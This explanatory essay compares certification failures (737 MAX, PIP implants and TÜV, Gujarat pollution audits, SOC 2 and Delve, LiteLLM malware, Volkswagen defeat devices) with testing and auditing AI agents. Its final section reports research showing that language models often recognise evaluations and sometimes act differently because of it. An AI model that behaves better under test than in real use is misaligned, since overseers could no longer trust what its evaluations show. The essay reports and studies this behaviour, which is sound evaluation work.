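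Many of the aircraft Boeing delivered also did not fully conform to their approved design. That design included an alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled it on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and did not tell the FAA or airlines until after the Lion Air crash. The FAA said the alert was not necessary to meet its safety rules, but had to work once it was part of the approved design. A conformity check on a finished aircraft could have found this fault, but finding the faulty assumptions about pilots would have meant validating the requirements themselves.

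### The safety record of certified airliners

In October 2019, even after the MAX crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review credited aircraft certification with a major role in airline safety. It put the five-year worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. American airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. Both figures include the period when the MAX crashed.

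Certification is only one reason for aviation's safety record. Crews and mechanics report faults, investigators publish the causes of accidents, regulators order mandatory fixes, and airlines retrain pilots. These measures correct designs that certifiers have wrongly approved. The record reflects both certification and these measures, so it can't show how safe flying would be with certification alone.

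The feedback system also failed between the two crashes. Nine days after the first, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to unwanted stabilizer movement, but it had deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft. In December 2018, the FAA estimated in a risk assessment that, without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

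The response to the second crash was much stronger. The grounding lasted more than 18 months. Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and stop activating repeatedly, and recommended the simulator training it had tried hard to avoid. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes a further evaluation of the redesigned system by an independent team of aircraft safety, system and flight test experts.

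### Giving an approved agent more power

Suppose the refund agent passes its tests with a $100 limit, and the shop later raises the limit to $1,000. The supplier retests the payment gate, which correctly enforces the new limit. Nobody retests the delivery database, because it has not changed. But one wrong delivery record could previously cost the shop at most $100 per refund, and can now cost $1,000. A sensible retest would start with what the agent can now do, and then examine everything that feeds its decisions. (EU law faces a related question when it decides which changes to an AI system count as a "substantial modification".)

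An agent could also repeat a mistake after a person corrects it, much like the repeated activations on the 737 MAX. If a clerk cancels a mistaken refund but the database still contains the error, the agent may issue the refund again. A test that stops after the first correction would not detect this.

Human approval needs the same scrutiny that the 4-second assumption should have had. A supplier might test it with an expert who knows that some of the requests are fraudulent, but a supervisor in the shop may approve hundreds of requests a day between other tasks. If the expert catches 95% of bad requests and the supervisor catches 60%, the supervisor lets through eight times as many. The shop can measure the supervisor's catch rate by slipping harmless fake requests into the normal queue without warning.

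The comparison with aircraft has limits. A shop can often recover a mistaken refund, and a supervisor usually has more than a few seconds to decide. MCAS also followed fixed rules, so engineers could have worked out exactly what it would do with a false reading. A language model may respond differently to the same input, which makes the effect of new permissions harder to predict.

Retesting an agent is much cheaper than test-flying an aircraft, so a supplier has less excuse for relying on an earlier version's results. But a crash is impossible to overlook, while a shop may never notice that its agent has paid the wrong customers. Agents also lack a feedback system as mature as aviation's, so a mistaken approval could go uncorrected for much longer.

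## PIP breast implants: certifying the maker's quality system

Boeing played down MCAS to the officials who approved it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) went further and sold a different product from the one it had described to its certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland. PIP said it filled its breast implants with a medical silicone gel from the American firm NuSil, but from October 2002 it filled many of them with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland kept renewing PIP's certificates until the French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010.

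### How a product gets the CE mark

By putting the CE mark on a product, a maker declares that it meets the EU laws that apply to it. These laws set essential requirements, which are broad aims such as protecting patients' health, and leave most of the technical detail to standards. European standards bodies write harmonised standards for this purpose. Makers don't have to follow them, but those that do get a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities and certifiers assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise. (The EU AI Act uses the same devices for some AI systems.)

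Makers of many low-risk products can assess their own work. Riskier products need a notified body, a certifier that a member state has judged competent and reported to the European Commission. The maker chooses the notified body and pays it.

The EU moved breast implants into Class III, its highest risk class for medical devices, in September 2003. Under Directive 93/42, the law at the time, the maker of a Class III device could choose between several routes to the CE mark. One required the notified body to test a specimen of the device. PIP used another, called full quality assurance. The Court of Justice of the European Union explains in *Arrêt de la Cour (première chambre)* (2017) that under this route the notified body audits the maker's quality system, reviews a file on the product's design and then inspects the maker periodically. If the system follows the harmonised standards, the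 notified body must presume that it meets the requirements.

The directive required periodic inspections, which would be a MUST in the terms Bradner defined for internet standards. It also allowed the notified body to visit without warning and run tests during the visit, but this was optional (a MAY).

### What TÜV's auditors looked at

The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, gives the dates of TÜV's decisions. TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997. It renewed the approval in October 2002, the month PIP began using the other gel. On 25 February 2004, PIP submitted its design file, which named the NuSil gel, and TÜV certified the design 19 days later. PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants of the certified type, which would have needed about six tonnes of gel at 300 grams each.

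German courts found that TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never consulted PIP's business records or ordered a check of the implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, counts 13 inspections over the longer period from October 1997 to January 2010, none of which found a breach of the rules.

The French courts reached a different conclusion about the records. They found that auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department during visits between November 2004 and February 2009. Auditors had told criminal investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such a visit. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its purchasing database but did not falsify the entries for NuSil gel. On this account, the auditors had the NuSil entries available but failed to compare them with the number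 of implants, which would have shown that the two didn't match.

PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they learned that an audit was coming. The French judges concluded that a surprise visit would necessarily have exposed the substitution. They also concluded that NuSil could have confirmed the shortfall if TÜV had asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

The problem came to light when doctors noticed abnormally high rupture rates, according to The Local. French inspectors visited the factory for two days, on 16 and 17 March 2010, and found that PIP had filled many implants with a gel other than NuSil's. TÜV had missed this for more than seven years, though its auditors had not arrived looking for fraud. The regulator, now called ANSM, ordered the implants off the market on 30 March.

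### How many women, and what harm

PIP sold nearly a million implants between 2001 and 2010. The Local reports that about 300,000 women in 65 countries received them, while Le Quotidien du Médecin gives a figure of 400,000 women. About 30,000 of the women were French, and more than 18,000 of those had had their implants removed by October 2018.

The main medical problems were ruptures and inflammation. A British report of June 2012 found that PIP implants ruptured about twice as often as others, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Medical Xpress (2013) reported that health officials in several countries judged the implants non-toxic and did not think they raised the risk of breast cancer. The number of removals, each of which required another operation, doesn't show how many implants failed, because the French health ministry advised women to have even intact ones removed as a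 precaution.

### Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that the purpose of TÜV's work was not to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough when nothing suggested irregularities in production.

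According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a French court had found TÜV liable, but every German court that had considered the question had found it not liable. Germany's Federal Court of Justice therefore asked the EU's highest court what the directive required.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, check devices or examine the maker's business records. But if evidence suggests that a device may not meet the requirements, the notified body must take all necessary steps to find out whether the certification can be maintained. The court accepted that notified bodies need some discretion, but reasoned that their duties would mean nothing if they could ignore such evidence. It also held that their work is meant to protect patients, but left national law to determine when patients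 can claim compensation.

The ruling leaves a gap. If a certifier has to investigate only when there is evidence of a problem, one that examines very little may never find enough to trigger that duty. The size of the gap depends largely on whether "evidence" includes only what the certifier noticed, or also what it should have noticed in records it had already examined.

### The French judgments

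In November 2013, the commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable and ordered it to pay each claimant €3,000 while experts assessed her individual losses. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned the judgment in 2015, but the Cour de cassation annulled the appeal court's decision in October 2018. According to an official answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the appeal judges had failed to ask whether TÜV would have seen from PIP's accounts that the company's gel purchases bore no relation to its implant sales.

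Two appeal courts then found against TÜV in 2021. The Paris appeal court, which had taken over the first case, limited TÜV's liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. In a second case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) admitted 13,456 claims and rejected 6,205.

The Cour de cassation reviewed these judgments in May 2023 and upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. It annulled part of the Aix judgment because the Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001 onward, even though the fraud began in late 2002 and the Aix court had itself found that TÜV should have spotted the mismatch at an audit in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent the question of compensation to the appeal court in Lyon.

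Payments to individuals have been modest. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported awards to 13 women that averaged €16,555. In January 2024, a court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, according to the Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024), which comes to at least €16,500 each. The Cour de cassation ruled on the affair again in January and June 2024. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite both rulings for the principle that a certifier can be liable if it should have made inspections, either unannounced or warranted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect.

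### TÜV's defence

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) presents TÜV as another victim. PIP gave its auditors design files, batch records and manufacturing instructions that described the approved gel, and systematically hid evidence of any other gel. TÜV says its legal role is "to verify the procedures implemented by the manufacturer, not to test the final products."

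Much of this is correct. The French criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of defrauding TÜV, and the Schmitt ruling confirms that TÜV had no general duty to test implants or arrive unannounced. But TÜV could also have been careless. The French judges mainly criticized it for missing an obvious mismatch in records it had checked, which it could have noticed without cutting open an implant.

TÜV gave the court a better reply to this criticism, arguing that the comparison required complex accounting because PIP bought many raw materials, made several kinds of implant and might have held gel in stock or cancelled orders. It said professional standards called for periodic audits and sampling, such as following randomly chosen batches through production, and that a full reconciliation would make sense only if there were already signs of a problem. TÜV also said that the reported rupture rate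 from 2002 to 2007 was around 0.04%, in line with other makers, and rose only in late 2009.

Hindsight makes the comparison look easier than it was. A reasonable auditor could easily have missed a small shortfall, but a year without any purchases of the only approved gel is much harder to excuse. An auditor who thought PIP was using old stock could have asked to see it. Sampling batches was also a weak defence against this kind of fraud, because if the maker falsifies every record, a random sample will contain only false ones. The reported rupture rate depended on implants failing and doctors reporting the failures, so it gave a warning about five years later than the purchase records could have.

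The French courts were therefore right, on these facts, to expect more of TÜV from November 2004, when the judges thought an audit should have led it to notice the fraud. TÜV's defence is much stronger for the first two years of the fraud, before that audit.

### What the 2017 regulation changed

The EU replaced the directive with the Medical Device Regulation, Regulation 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021 and requires some checks that were optional under the old directive. Under the full quality assurance route, a notified body must now audit the maker at least once a year and visit unannounced at least once every five years. During the unannounced visit, it must normally test a sample of finished devices or a sample from production against the technical file.

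For Class III devices, the regulation also requires tests of the materials essential to the device's integrity. Where appropriate, the notified body must check that the quantities of material the maker bought or produced match the number of finished devices. PIP would have failed this check in 2004.

The regulation tightened supervision of the certifiers too. Experts from the Commission and other member states help assess an organisation before it becomes a notified body, and national authorities must reassess each one every year. But the maker still chooses and pays its notified body.

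Five years is a long time between surprise visits. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so at least one visit would have taken place during it under the minimum schedule, but perhaps only after PIP had sold hundreds of thousands of implants. In 2013, before the regulation, the Commission recommended a surprise visit at least every three years.

The reform has also been slow. Notified bodies could not process all the applications, and the EU feared that hospitals would run short of devices. In March 2023 it extended the deadlines for devices with certificates under the old rules, to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Delays in certification harm patients if they keep useful devices off the market. The reform's benefits are harder to measure, because nobody can count the makers that decided not to cheat. There is still a good argument for surprise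 visits, because PIP's employees relied on advance notice to hide the gel.

### Comparing the process with the product

A quality-system certificate is evidence about a process, so its value depends on whether anyone compares the company's procedures with what it makes. TÜV could have found no faults in PIP's paperwork without learning anything about the gel in the implants.

The same goes for a company that runs an AI agent and holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI. Its written procedure might require new tests before any change of model. Suppose the supplier of the refund agent tested it with one model, then switched to a cheaper one and left the change out of its records. An auditor who reads only the procedure and the change log will find nothing wrong. But the supplier also receives bills from the AI companies whose models it rents. If the agent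 handled 20,000 conversations last year and the supplier paid nothing for the tested model, the auditor can see the problem without understanding machine learning.

An auditor could check human approvals in a similar way, by comparing the number of refunds above $100 on the payment company's statement with the number of approvals in the agent's log. If the statement shows 400 such refunds and the log shows 150 approvals, 250 refunds were paid without a recorded approval, even if the written approval procedure is sound.

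## Auditors paid by the audited: the Gujarat experiment and Delve

PIP chose TÜV Rheinland and paid its fees. The case can't show how much the payment mattered, because nobody knows what TÜV's auditors would have found if someone else had hired them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that comes much closer to an answer. The researchers changed who hired and paid the auditors at randomly chosen factories and compared the results with those from factories that kept the old arrangement.

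### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. An audit firm visits in each of three seasons, samples the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state's pollution regulator. The factory picks the firm and pays it.

The system had strong safeguards on paper, but they did more to make auditors competent than independent. Auditors needed degrees in relevant subjects, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

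Audit prices were so low that many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Doing the work properly cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Factories reported paying about $480 on average, and some auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the Gujarati cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, Duflo and colleagues picked an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice. The auditor received a flat $900 from a central fund, whatever the readings showed. Engineers from independent colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.

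In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter earned $800, and the least accurate quarter earned $700. Late that year, the engineers also ran backchecks at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors.

### How many passes were false

The old system produced many false passes. The limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors reported that 93% of factories met it. They placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the backchecks, only 19% of readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

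Adding up the researchers' estimates for all pollutants gives these approximate rates:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (false passes) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false passes by 81%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many chimney particle readings just under the limit.

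Some of the gap under the old system could be no fault of the auditors, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day, while the backcheckers arrived unannounced. But advance notice doesn't explain why so many readings landed just under the limit, or why the gap shrank under the new system, where factories still knew the audit dates.

Better auditors don't explain the improvement either. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass under the new one. This is the most useful result for anyone designing a certification scheme, because the same firms reported differently when their incentives changed.

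It is hard to tell which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, fixed pay and backchecks together. They had reason to combine them, since a fixed fee, for example, would achieve little if factories could still choose a lenient auditor. There is some separate evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Reported pollution rose sharply when this pay began, at the start of the second year, though the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also found tentative signs that auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a recent backcheck.

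### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. For scale, one standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, was 203 milligrams per litre in the backchecks of factories whose wastewater got no further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations in that measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

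The size of the overall effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were real, because these factories had violated the rules before and their other samples were also bad.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, many of which probably remained over the limit, so pass rates alone would not have shown most of the benefit.

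Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories. Accurate audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had ignored them.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. About 30% of the factories filed no audit in a given year, although correcting for this did not change the main conclusions. Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence about auditor incentives than a scandal like PIP's, because it compared similar factories under both systems.

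### Inspections and workplace injuries

Government inspections can also reduce harm. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for safety inspections with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible for inspection but not inspected.

The random choice matters because inspectors often go where accidents have just happened. Injuries at such places tend to fall back towards normal even without an inspection, which can make inspections look more effective than they are.

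In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the comparison group. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or firm survival. A 9% reduction is modest for one workplace, but it amounts to many fewer injuries when a state inspects thousands.

This result supports inspection more than private certification. The firms did not choose or pay the inspectors, who looked at the workplace itself and could order changes. A certifier that a company pays to read its procedures once a year sees less and has more reason to be lenient.

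### Backchecks for AI agents

A regulator or a group of large buyers could apply the Gujarat system to AI agents. It would assign the testers, pay them enough to do the work, and send a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests on the agent customers actually use. An insurer that pays for agents' mistakes would have its own reason to want accurate tests. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate for agents, combines certification with insurance.

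Agents would be harder to backcheck than chimneys because they can respond differently to the same message. Suppose an auditor reports that the refund agent wrongly paid out in 2 of 200 attempts to trick it, and the second team counts 20 in 200. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. But it could explain a count of 5, so the second team would then have no grounds to accuse the auditor. The team would also have to check that the supplier hadn't changed the model between the two tests.

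Certifiers of agents may be tempted to check documents instead, because this is cheaper and already common in the software industry. The industry's two best-known security credentials are the SOC 2 report and the ISO 27001 certificate.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 attest

A company that gives customer data to a software supplier wants to know that the supplier will protect that data. A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report gives an outside accountant's opinion on the supplier's controls, such as requiring a manager's approval before new code goes live.

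Amy Pawlicki is a vice president of AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, which publishes the standards for SOC 2 examinations. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, she stresses that SOC 2 is not a certification. A licensed accountant examines whether suitable controls exist and work, and gives the same level of assurance as in an audit of financial statements. The examination can cover any of five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Two suppliers can therefore display the same SOC 2 badge after very different examinations, and a buyer has to read the report to find out what the accountant examined.

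Reports also come in two types. For a Type I report, the accountant judges the design of the controls on a particular date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose a supplier made 600 changes to its code last year, and the accountant picks 25 at random and finds a manager's approval for each. This is useful evidence, but the accountant could plausibly get the same result even if managers hadn't approved about 11% of the changes.

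ISO/IEC 27001 is a management system standard, like ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, and covers information security. The supplier identifies its security risks, chooses controls for them, and regularly reviews whether the controls work. A certification body audits this system, not the supplier's products, and issues a certificate for a stated scope, such as the whole company or a single product team.

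Both credentials take a lot of paperwork, so start-ups began selling software that collects the evidence automatically. Pawlicki welcomes tools that help suppliers prepare and accountants work faster, but she is concerned about vendors that promise a quick, cheap "SOC certification" at a flat price. She says some vendors have allegedly promised favourable opinions in advance and drafted standard reports that accountants signed without doing any other work. This resembles the Gujarat audits, which often cost less than the measurements would have.

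### The allegations against Delve

Delve is one of these start-ups. Its founders include Karun Kaushik, the chief executive, and Selin Kocalar. According to the business magazine Inc., Delve's customers received an anonymous email in December 2025 with a spreadsheet that allegedly contained hundreds of leaked SOC 2 reports. The sender claimed that the reports were all identical. Kaushik confirmed the leak a few days later, but told customers that it did not affect the validity of their reports.

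On 19 March 2026, an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, publicly alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company had faked compliance and misled hundreds of customers into thinking they met the standards. DeepDelver pointed out that leaked reports used exactly the same words to describe how well a security procedure worked. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises two main accusations: that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and that it sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. The Tech (2026), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that DeepDelver also claimed Delve was fast because it skipped major requirements.

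Delve denies this. In a blog post the next day, it disputed much of DeepDelver's account, including the claims about its use of templates. A press report that Infinity Compliance (2026) reposted quotes the company as writing, "We have never signed an audit report." Delve said independent auditors review the evidence and make the final decision. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the accusations "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". Kaushik said the accusations relied on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

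By then Delve was no longer part of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. The Tech describes this as a removal, while Kocalar called it "parting ways". An investor can drop a company for many reasons, so the split doesn't show whether the accusations are true.

Identical wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because many small software companies use the same cloud services and have similar controls, and accountants reuse standard phrases. The press report also describes the leaked files as drafts, which an auditor might have changed later. It would be more suspicious if companies with different risks had received the same risk assessment, or if every auditor had tested the same number of items and found no problems.

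Even if Delve never signed an audit report, its reply also leaves open whether the auditors who signed them did much work. The auditors' working papers could settle this, because they should show which items each auditor tested, when, and with what result.

A platform can also put more pressure on an auditor than a single factory in Gujarat could, because an auditor who annoys the platform may lose every customer it would have sent, not just the one client who got a bad report. This pressure would exist even if the platform never asked for a favourable report.

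### What the accountants have done since

The AICPA has opened an inquiry but has not announced a finding against Delve. In a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page, it says it is "looking into" anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. It promises to act against members who did not follow professional standards and to help state authorities deal with unlicensed firms. The AICPA has power over accountants but not over software vendors, so it could find fault with auditors without deciding what Delve did.

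AICPA has also told its peer reviewers to look harder at SOC 2 work. In peer review, accountants from outside a firm check the quality of its audits. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that, under guidance from May 2026, looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. For instance, if the timelines look unreasonably short, the reviewer may select about five SOC 2 examinations led by different partners and compare the reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the firm did not adapt its work to each client. AICPA classes such work as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its procedures or pay for outside reviews.

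Carl Mayes, another AICPA vice president, said some firms were relying too heavily on these platforms. Pawlicki believes that most suppliers hire credible accountants and most accountants use the tools properly. She may be right, but she gives no figures, and AICPA represents the accountants who do this work. Before the Gujarat experiment, people in the industry agreed that the audits were unreliable, but they needed the backchecks to find out how often the audits were wrong.

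The new peer review should make copied reports easier to catch. It is weaker than a backcheck because the reviewer mainly compares files with other files, so an auditor who invented different details for each client could pass. To backcheck a SOC 2 report, a second accountant would have to test a fresh sample of the controls on the supplier's systems.

The customers carry much of the risk. IANS points out that legal liability for a flawed report may fall on the companies that relied on it. A start-up that bought a report in good faith may have promised its own clients that it met the standard.

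### Malware in LiteLLM

On 24 March 2026, five days after DeepDelver's article, malware appeared in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that lets developers connect their software to hundreds of language models. LiteLLM was displaying SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials at the time.

An attacker had put malicious code into versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) puts the upload at 10:39 UTC. PyPI blocked the versions at 13:38, about three hours later.

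NSCC's *Security Alert* (2026), a warning to users of Singapore's national supercomputing centre, explains that the code ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program never called LiteLLM. The code searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys that give access to other computers, and environment variables, where developers often store passwords. It sent what it found to the attacker. For version 1.82.7, the record in OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source software, lists the malicious code in a different file, the one for LiteLLM's proxy server.

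In the HP forum post *LiteLLM*, janetteguzman (2026) relays LiteLLM's explanation that the attacker got in through Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM used Trivy in its automated build process, and a compromised copy exposed a maintainer's login details, which allowed the attacker to publish releases that looked genuine.

People noticed the malware quickly because of a bug, which according to the security company Trend Micro (2026) made it start endless copies of itself until the computer crashed. Callum McMahon used Anthropic's Claude to help confirm what was happening and reported the malware to PyPI (Willison, 2026). A more careful attacker might have gone undetected for much longer.

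### Were LiteLLM's credentials sound?

The attack is only weak evidence about this, because a supplier with excellent controls can still have a break-in, and a supplier with a fabricated report can go years without a break-in.

Suppose that, before the attack, someone saw a 10% chance that a supplier's report was fabricated. Suppose also that suppliers with fabricated reports suffer this kind of attack twice as often as those with honest ones. After the attack, the chance of fabrication would rise to about 18%. That is a good reason to ask questions, but the report would still be much more likely to be honest.

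The auditor's working papers would be far better evidence, because they would show whether anyone had examined LiteLLM's controls, including those for publishing software, and tested whether staff followed them.

### Would sound credentials have covered this attack?

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits might have covered part of it, since both standards deal with access to important systems, changes to software and risks from suppliers. A thorough auditor could have asked who could publish a LiteLLM release, whether a second person had to approve it, and how the company checked the tools in its build process.

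Pinning, a well-known precaution, means that a program accepts only a particular version of each component. The HP post reports that LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, pinned its components and was unaffected. Pinning a clean version of Trivy in the build process could have kept the compromised one out. But SOC 2 lets a company choose its own controls, so an honest auditor could have given a favourable opinion to a company that didn't pin its build tools. The auditor might even have counted LiteLLM's use of a vulnerability scanner in its favour.

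The audit may also not have covered the part of LiteLLM that was attacked. LiteLLM releases a package on PyPI that anyone can install on their own computer. A SOC 2 report covers the system that the company describes in it, which could be a hosted service instead. Customers can't tell from the badge alone which of these the accountant examined.

Even an accountant who tested the controls in January and found them all working could not have known that a build tool would be compromised in March. The malicious versions were available for about three hours, and an annual examination isn't meant to detect something that brief.

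If a shop ran its refund agent through one of these versions, a thief could have stolen the key to its payment account and sent refund requests straight to the payment company, bypassing the agent and its $100 gate. The gate would still have passed all its tests. To reduce this risk, the shop could pin its version of LiteLLM and keep the payment key on a separate machine that enforces the $100 limit itself and never gives the agent the key.

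## Systems that behave differently under test: Volkswagen engines and AI models

Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls just for that day. Volkswagen automated this with software in its diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). AI developers now have a related problem, because their models can often distinguish tests from real use.

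### How the cars recognised the laboratory

In an official emissions test, the car stands on rollers and follows a schedule of speeds. The schedule is public and always the same so that regulators can compare cars fairly, but this also makes the test easy to recognise. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen's software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the test, the car ran its full emissions controls. In normal driving it weakened them and emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, at up to 40 times the legal standard.

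The emissions tests of Volkswagen's cars relied on the false assumption that a car behaves in use as it does under test. The laboratories measured the cars correctly, so repeating the test would only have produced more passes. The limits were reasonable, the instruments worked, and customers bought the same design that the regulator had approved.

In 2014, West Virginia University researchers working with the International Council on Clean Transportation exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads with portable instruments. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports high emissions from both older cars and newer ones with a different exhaust treatment, so a fault in one type of device was an unlikely explanation. The results led the EPA and California's regulator to investigate, although the road tests didn't reveal the software.

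The EPA issued its notice on 18 September 2015. It covered four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* puts the number at roughly 482,000 cars in the United States. In a briefing for Congress, Yacobucci (2015) reported the EPA's statements that Volkswagen had admitted installing the software and that the cars exceeded the standards by 10 to 40 times.

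The EU has since added a road test to the laboratory one. New car models have had to pass it since September 2017, with portable instruments measuring their emissions on public roads. The road test is closer to real driving, but its results are harder to reproduce because traffic, weather and the driver vary. The EU therefore allowed nitrogen oxide emissions on the road to reach 2.1 times the laboratory limit at first, and later about 1.5 times.

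### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked AI models to tell them apart. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, report that the best score among nine leading models was 0.83, and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5.

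Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 transcripts and 12 newer models. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families outscored the older ones.

These scores depend partly on the choice of transcripts. All the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in their ratings of real conversations. The experiment also asks the models directly, so it shows what they can recognise when prompted, but a model may never consider the question while working. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound, although they had to assume that the models answered honestly.

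### Acting differently because of it

Recognising a test makes the result misleading only if it changes behaviour. A cashier who spots a mystery shopper but serves everyone the same way still gives the shop a fair result. An AI model may behave better when it detects that it is being graded, or worse when it treats the situation as a simulation where nobody can get hurt.

One of the newest measurements is in the system card for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, the document that reports the model's safety tests. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model found signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32%, 35% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a forum user called cheema objects that the card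 gives little idea of what the model would have done if it hadn't treated the situation as a test. The objection is fair, because a reader can't correct a misbehaviour rate without knowing whether the awareness raised or lowered it, and by how much.

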